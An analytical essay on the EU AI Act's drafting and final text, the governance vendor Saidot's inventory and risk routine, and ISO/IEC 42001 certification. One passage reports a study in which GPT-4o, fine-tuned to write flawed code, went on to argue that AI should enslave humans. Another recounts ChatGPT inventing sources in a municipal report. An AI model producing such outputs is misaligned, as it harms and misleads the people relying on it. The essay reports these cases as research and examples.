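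They also opposed a new duty on every deployer of a high-risk system to assess its effects on fundamental rights, notify the authorities and consult representatives of the people affected. Employers would also have to reach an agreement with workers' representatives. Haataja and Bryson thought consultation was good practice, but argued that hiring changes lives whether or not software is involved, and that if only AI users had to do an assessment, companies would pretend their systems were not AI. They added that HR departments had found AI useful for getting around human biases, but this was hearsay, and they admitted nobody would say so on the record.

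The argument about avoidance is better than the one about hiring. A biased tool can repeat the same error for every employer that buys it, whereas a biased recruiter affects only the applicants they see. That is a reason for an extra check when software ranks people. Haataja and Bryson themselves accepted that the harms depend on how a deployer uses a system, which the provider can't fully assess in advance.

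Haataja and Bryson sided with Parliament on foundation models, the large models that other companies adapt to many tasks, because they thought the severity of a model's risks depends on its application. The member states' governments wanted to treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if anyone could use it for a high-risk task, which would cover almost all of them. Under Parliament's version, a company that adapted a general model for recruitment would become the provider of the recruitment system. The model's developer would have separate duties to evaluate the model, manage its risks, document it for the companies that build on it, and summarise the copyrighted material used in training.

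These duties looked affordable for the companies concerned. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated their cost at 0.07% to 1.34% of the capital needed to build a model. The estimate assumed San Francisco salaries, five people working full-time for three months, and a second outside evaluation because the model had failed the first.

### Did they change their minds?

The Commission's draft gave individuals no way to complain to an authority about an AI system. In 2022 Haataja and Bryson said this "seems logical", because ordinary people lack the information and skills to judge whether a system complies. They preferred to rely on monitoring by providers and deployers, a planned AI liability law, and voluntary feedback channels, which they wanted the Act to encourage. When Parliament added a right to complain a year later, they welcomed it as "long awaited by many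 (including us)", without mentioning that they had earlier defended its absence.

The later position is better. Someone refused a job can report that something looks wrong without auditing the software, because the authority can do that. Parliament's draft also let people ask the deployer to explain the system's part in the decision, which would give them some of the information they lacked. The 2022 argument relied partly on the Commission's proposal for an AI liability directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn.

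Their views on participation changed less than it seems. In 2022 they regretted that companies could ignore the people affected, and in 2023 they opposed making companies consult them. But the 2022 proposal was mainly about giving communities a voice in governance, such as in writing standards, and they had asked for any participation requirement to be proportionate. They could consistently support that and still reject compulsory consultation for every deployment. Their position leaves the original problem largely unsolved, because vendors still don't have to consult job applicants.

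### What became law

The EU published the final Act in July 2024 and amended it two years later. The table compares the main positions in the three papers with the current law. The rule on fines comes from *Chapter XII* of the Act, and the data rule comes from the European Commission's official consolidated text of *Article 10*.

| What Haataja and Bryson wanted | The Act since July 2026 |
|---|---|
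| Fines for public authorities | Article 99 lets each member state decide how far to fine them. |
| Data rules that providers can meet | Article 10 requires data free of errors "to the best extent possible", and measures to find and reduce bias. |
| A fixed list of high-risk uses | Article 6 exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, on the provider's own assessment. |
| No rights assessment for every deployer | Article 27 requires one mainly from public bodies, private firms providing public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. |
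| No duty on companies to ensure AI literacy | Article 4 now requires them only to support it among staff. |
| Duties that match a system's impact | Articles 11, 17 and 63 lighten duties for smaller companies. |
| The company that adapts a general system answers for the result | Article 25 makes that company the provider. |
| A right to complain (from 2023) | Article 85 provides one. |

Haataja and Bryson got much of what they asked for, including the word "deployer" instead of the ambiguous "user". But this is weak evidence that they influenced the Act, since many other people were making similar arguments.

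Haataja and Bryson's clearest defeat was on self-exemption, which lets a provider decide that its own system is not high-risk. The provider must record its reasons before selling the system and show them to an authority on request. It must also register the system in the EU database, though the 2026 amendments removed two of the items it has to enter. Registration is a useful safeguard because a journalist could search for hiring tools whose makers say they are not high-risk. However, systems for policing, migration and border control go into a section of the database that the public can't see. Cath and Jansen had criticised the city registers for a similar gap, because they left out police systems.

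Small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked enterprises may now set up a simplified quality management system, which addresses the worry about those systems. But this relief depends on the size of the company, whereas Haataja and Bryson's example was about the number of people affected. A start-up with ten employees could qualify for simplified documentation even if its system were used to judge 40 million people.

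The amended Article 25 goes beyond what Haataja and Bryson thought necessary. In 2023 they expected competition to push developers of general-purpose systems to help the companies that build on them. The law now requires the original provider to hand over documentation, disclose known failures and give technical access. A provider that refuses can be fined, but it can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

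The original bans have applied since February 2025. A new ban on AI that produces child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The high-risk requirements were due to apply in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

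The main reason was the lack of standards. The Commission had asked for them by April 2025, and the standards bodies missed that deadline and a later one, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. By then they had published one, on quality management. Haataja and Bryson had counted on standards to make self-assessment reliable, so the delay affects a part of the Act they had defended.

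Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, regards the Act as overregulation and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real", a way for the EU to buy time. That description of the amendments is fair for a large company selling a hiring tool, which will face much the same requirements 16 months later, but it understates the changes for small firms.

The delay also lets more systems avoid the requirements. If a company puts a hiring tool on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules won't apply to it unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. In 2022, four years before the delay and while the Act was still a draft, Haataja and Bryson told companies not to use missing standards as an excuse for poor documentation, and to start adopting the required practices gradually.

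## How Saidot turns AI governance into a routine, from inventory to generative AI

Saidot sells software for this kind of preparation. Customers use it to keep an AI inventory, an internal list of the AI systems they build, buy or use, and to record each system's risks and what staff have done about them. An organisation could keep the same records in a spreadsheet, but Saidot argues in its listing on the software review site G2, *Saidot Reviews*, that spreadsheets and questionnaires fall out of date the moment a model changes.

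### A hypothetical chatbot, step by step

A hypothetical city uses a chatbot, bought from a local vendor, to answer residents' questions about housing benefit. The vendor uses a language model from a much larger supplier.

The routine starts when an employee enters the chatbot's purpose and intended users in the inventory. Information Age's *The AI inventory is the EU AI Act artefact most teams underestimate* recommends also recording the vendor, the type of input data, what happens to the output, the point where a human reviews it and the date of the last review. The entry also needs an owner, here the head of the benefits office, who has the authority to switch the chatbot off. Information Age adds an "evidence owner", a named person who must request and keep the vendor's documents.

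Next, the employee links the chatbot to the language model, the vendor and the benefit guidance it draws on. Saidot stores these links in a knowledge graph, a database of items and the connections between them. If the city used the same language model in nine systems, a spreadsheet would list it in nine rows, and someone would have to find and correct each one after a change. In the graph, the model is a single item linked to all nine systems, so it needs to be corrected only once.

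The links also help staff find risks. According to G2, Saidot's library has more than 260 AI risks, 620 controls (measures that reduce a risk) and 110 policies, plus risk analyses of more than 100 models and products. If the library lists making up facts as a risk of the language model, the chatbot inherits that risk automatically. The city still has to work out the risks of its own use, such as that a resident who gets the wrong deadline could miss a month's benefit.

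Software Advice's *Saidot* describes how Saidot's risk assessments rate likelihood and impact. Suppose the city scores both from 1 to 5, multiplies them and sets a limit of 10. It gives the risk of wrong answers a 4 on both, for a score of 16. As controls, the city requires the chatbot to link to the official page behind each answer and staff to test it on 200 past questions before launch. The chatbot gets four wrong. Staff file the results as evidence and lower the likelihood to 2, which brings the score to 8. The head of benefits accepts the remaining risk and signs the entry.

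Six months later the supplier replaces the model. Saidot and Velatir, a company that sells approval software, call the next step "trigger-based governance" in Velatir's *Why and how to build AI trust through governance and control*. A change to a model or its data automatically starts a new risk assessment or check of the controls. Staff repeat the test, and the new model gets 18 of the 200 questions wrong, mostly because it confuses last year's income limits with this year's. They raise the likelihood back to 4, which brings the score to 16, so the head of benefits restricts the chatbot to giving links until the supplier fixes the model.

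### Where the routine can fail

The routine can't help with a system that nobody has listed. Velatir's *The EDPS report reveals what most organizations already suspect* argues that asking departments what they use rarely works, because staff may not recognise a fraud-detection tool as AI and some adopt tools without approval. Velatir has a commercial interest in this argument, but the explanation is plausible. In the hypothetical city, if a benefits officer pasted residents' letters into a free chatbot, the chatbot would not appear in the inventory. Saidot's pricing, which starts at €1,000 a month, may also slightly discourage complete lists. Software Advice notes that the plans differ by how many AI systems they support, so a customer near its limit would save money by leaving some out.

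Entries also go stale. For example, Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check still described a decision as upcoming two years after the pilot ended. Information Age calls this kind of record a "dead register" and says that naming an evidence owner prevents it. Automatic updates solve only part of the problem, because the graph can respond only to changes that a person or system has entered. Saidot and Velatir warn that bought models "may update without notice". If the supplier swapped the model under the same name, the city might learn of it from residents who got wrong answers. Repeating the 200 questions every month would be an easy safeguard, since it doesn't depend on the supplier announcing the change.

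Many suppliers have little reason to disclose more than they must. A medium-sized city can use its contract to demand evidence from its chatbot vendor, but it has almost no leverage over the company that trained the model. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wants regulators to require mechanisms for passing critical information along AI supply chains. One reason is that models change quickly and have so many uses that it is hard to tell who is responsible for a harm.

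The last weakness is that a control may exist only in the records. Saidot's graph passes controls as well as risks between linked items, which saves work when the control is real. But if someone wrongly records that staff review the model's answers, the mistake could spread to all nine systems. According to Software Advice, the platform generates plans for testing and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), but someone still has to carry them out.

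Saidot and Velatir's leading example is a case of this kind from the Norwegian municipality of Tromsø, which had to release 673 pages of chat logs in 2025. According to the two companies, the logs showed that ChatGPT had written entire sections of an official report, with invented sources that nobody had checked. The project leader had told it, "Fill out the rest. No need for further quality control." An inventory entry for ChatGPT would not have prevented this. The companies accept that records are not enough. They propose that Saidot's software track AI systems and the controls they need, while Velatir's holds back a system's output until a qualified person approves it. They say this would have stopped the project leader, but it would have done so only if the approver was someone else and had enough time to look up the sources.

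Almost everything public about how well Saidot's product works comes from the company. Software Advice's listing has no user ratings.

### Is the risk in the use or in the model?

Haataja discussed generative AI on the podcast *How AI Happens* in October 2024. According to the notes in Sama's *Saidot CEO Meeri Haataja* (2024), she said that "use and use-context-related risks are the major source of risks". The hypothetical city could use one language model both to suggest names for a library's reading club and to explain benefit rules. The model would be equally prone to inventing facts in both uses, but only in the second could an invented fact leave someone unable to pay their rent.

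She also said that third-party risks are "way bigger" with generative AI. A city that trains a small model on its own records knows what is in the data, but with the chatbot it depends on a vendor and on the vendor's supplier, which it may never deal with directly. In *3 Ways to Tame ChatGPT*, a 2022 article for Wired, Haataja had already argued that flaws in a foundation model pass to the applications that companies build on it, and called for transparency along the whole supply chain.

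On the podcast she described the aim of governance as keeping risk at an acceptable level. That is sensible, because a city that insisted on zero risk could not run a chatbot or even a telephone helpline. But this aim doesn't settle who decides what is acceptable. In the example, the head of benefits accepts a risk that falls on tenants, and the routine doesn't require her to ask them.

The strongest objection to Haataja's emphasis on use is that some dangers come with the model, whatever a customer does with it. A model that can help people write malware is dangerous if someone steals it or gets around its safeguards, and a customer's inventory would not cover that use. Developers may not discover a dangerous capability until after release. Training can also change a model in ways unrelated to its intended use. For their 2025 paper *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained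 OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. Its answers to questions on unrelated subjects then included harmful advice and arguments that AI should enslave humans. Such content appeared in about a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions. A city that assessed the model only for its work on housing benefit would have no reason to test for this.

Haataja might reply that she called use the "major" source of risk, which allows for other sources, and that Saidot's library covers the risks of individual models. In October 2024 the company mailed six-fingered gloves to Sam Altman, Ursula von der Leyen and others, as a joke about the extra fingers in AI-generated pictures. In the press release, Saidot quoted Haataja as saying that the "black box" nature of AI is no excuse for leaving known problems unsolved, and that governance "requires action and collaboration from all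 parts of the AI value chain". She and Bryson had also accepted separate duties for developers of foundation models.

So she would probably answer that the developer should deal with dangers in the model and the deployer with dangers in its use. That division is reasonable for the city, which could not test a model for dangerous capabilities. It is less reassuring about theft and misuse, which only the developer can prevent, whatever records a customer keeps. Haataja's claim is probably right for the typical Saidot customer, but it is a poor guide to where the worst harms might come from.

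### How Saidot treats AI agents

Saidot now markets itself as "agent-first", according to *Saidot*, a listing by the French industry association Numeum. An AI agent uses other software to carry out tasks in several steps. Saidot's Agent Catalogue records each agent's purpose, its level of autonomy, the tools it can use and the risks it inherits. The platform automatically assesses each agent's risk level and connects to Microsoft's service for running agents, according to CybersecTools' *Saidot AI Governance Platform*.

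If the city let its chatbot submit benefit applications as well as answer questions, the model would stay the same, but a misunderstanding could put a false statement into someone's official file. This fits Haataja's view that use matters most, and it explains why the catalogue has fields for tools and autonomy. Catching faults in time is harder, because an agent could file hundreds of faulty applications before the next scheduled review. Information Age warns that annual policy reviews are too slow for agents. Software Advice describes a feature that takes in events from running systems and uses them to start governance actions. Whether this catches a fault in time depends on what the customer monitors, and a false but neatly completed application may not look like a fault.

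Saidot also offers to automate governance work, with human oversight. This could keep records more up to date, but an organisation that lets software write its risk assessments still needs someone to read them.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

The city might ask its vendor to prove that it manages AI properly, and the vendor might offer a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001. This international management-system standard, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI and does not test any particular product. According to ISO's summary, an organisation must set up a system to manage its AI, assess risks and impacts across each AI system's life, monitor the results and keep improving. The standard applies to organisations that develop, sell or only use AI. Saidot's routine includes much of the same work, and the company advertises compliance workflows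 that follow the AI Act and "numerous international standards".

A certificate means that an outside auditor found that the organisation's management system meets the standard, within a stated scope. For example, the certificate of Auditdata, a Copenhagen company, covers the use of AI to support software development, in consulting and in internal processes. It also states that it "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services". If the chatbot vendor had a certificate like this, the city would know that the vendor has a system for managing its own use of AI, but not how often the chatbot gives wrong answers.

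The certificate doesn't show compliance with the AI Act either. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match those of the quality management system the Act requires. According to the Commission's research centre, the JRC, this is because existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations, whereas the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights. For example, a company could manage the risk of bad publicity from a biased hiring tool without making the tool fairer.

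ISO/IEC 42001 also has practical gaps. BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared it with the Act's Article 17 in slides from July 2026 and found that it doesn't cover reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities. Organisations can also choose which of the standard's controls to apply.

European standards bodies therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, for Article 17. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and lists it as in force from 14 October. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, explains that following the standard gives a company the legal presumption of compliance only if the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to it. Even then, the presumption would cover only the quality management system, and a high-risk provider would still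 have to meet the Act's other requirements. The hypothetical benefits chatbot is probably not high-risk while it only answers questions. If it began to assess who qualifies for benefits, evidence under EN 18286 would be more useful to the city than an ISO certificate.

### Saidot's business and Haataja's arguments

Saidot also surveyed business leaders and decision makers in European companies that actively use AI, as Alsop (2024) reported in *EU AI Act seen as a positive move*. The survey found that 27% of businesses had not started preparing for the Act and 61% of leaders did not know enough about its contents to begin. Yet 68% expected to comply within 12 months. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% of them expected to comply within 12 months but did not know enough to start preparing.

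The published results include no sample size, and the announcement also promoted Saidot's library as a solution, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The general finding is believable, because a later Deloitte survey of 500 managers in Germany, which Tech Monitor covered, found that 48.6% of companies had not seriously engaged with implementing the Act.

Saidot's customers include the Scottish Government and Deloitte, according to Tech.eu's *Finnish AI governance startup Saidot secures €1.75M for safe AI implementation*. The company raised €1.75 million in early-stage (seed) funding in 2023, including €250,000 from Business Finland, a public funding agency. The venture capital firm Crowberry Capital and the Finnish investor Ventic led the round.

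In November 2024 Saidot announced a partnership with Microsoft that lets customers import their lists of models from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Haataja said many data scientists struggle to connect their everyday work on models with their organisation's risk and compliance processes. The integration makes the inventory more complete with less typing. The partnership also means Saidot may have to describe the risks of AI products sold by Microsoft, which brings it customers.

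Saidot also has some access to officials. The Finnish State Treasury (Valtiokonttori) consulted it, along with agencies and larger suppliers such as IBM and Microsoft, for *Tekoälyn hallinta* (2025), a publication on governing AI.

Haataja therefore profits when organisations choose or are required to document their AI. Some of her positions on the Act would clearly have helped her business, such as a broad definition of AI and no self-exemption for providers. Others would have cost it sales. For example, she and Bryson opposed rights assessments that would have sent thousands of employers looking for templates and software. That makes it hard to dismiss her legal arguments as marketing. Her claims about what the routine achieves need more caution, because she sells it and there is no independent evidence that it prevents harm.
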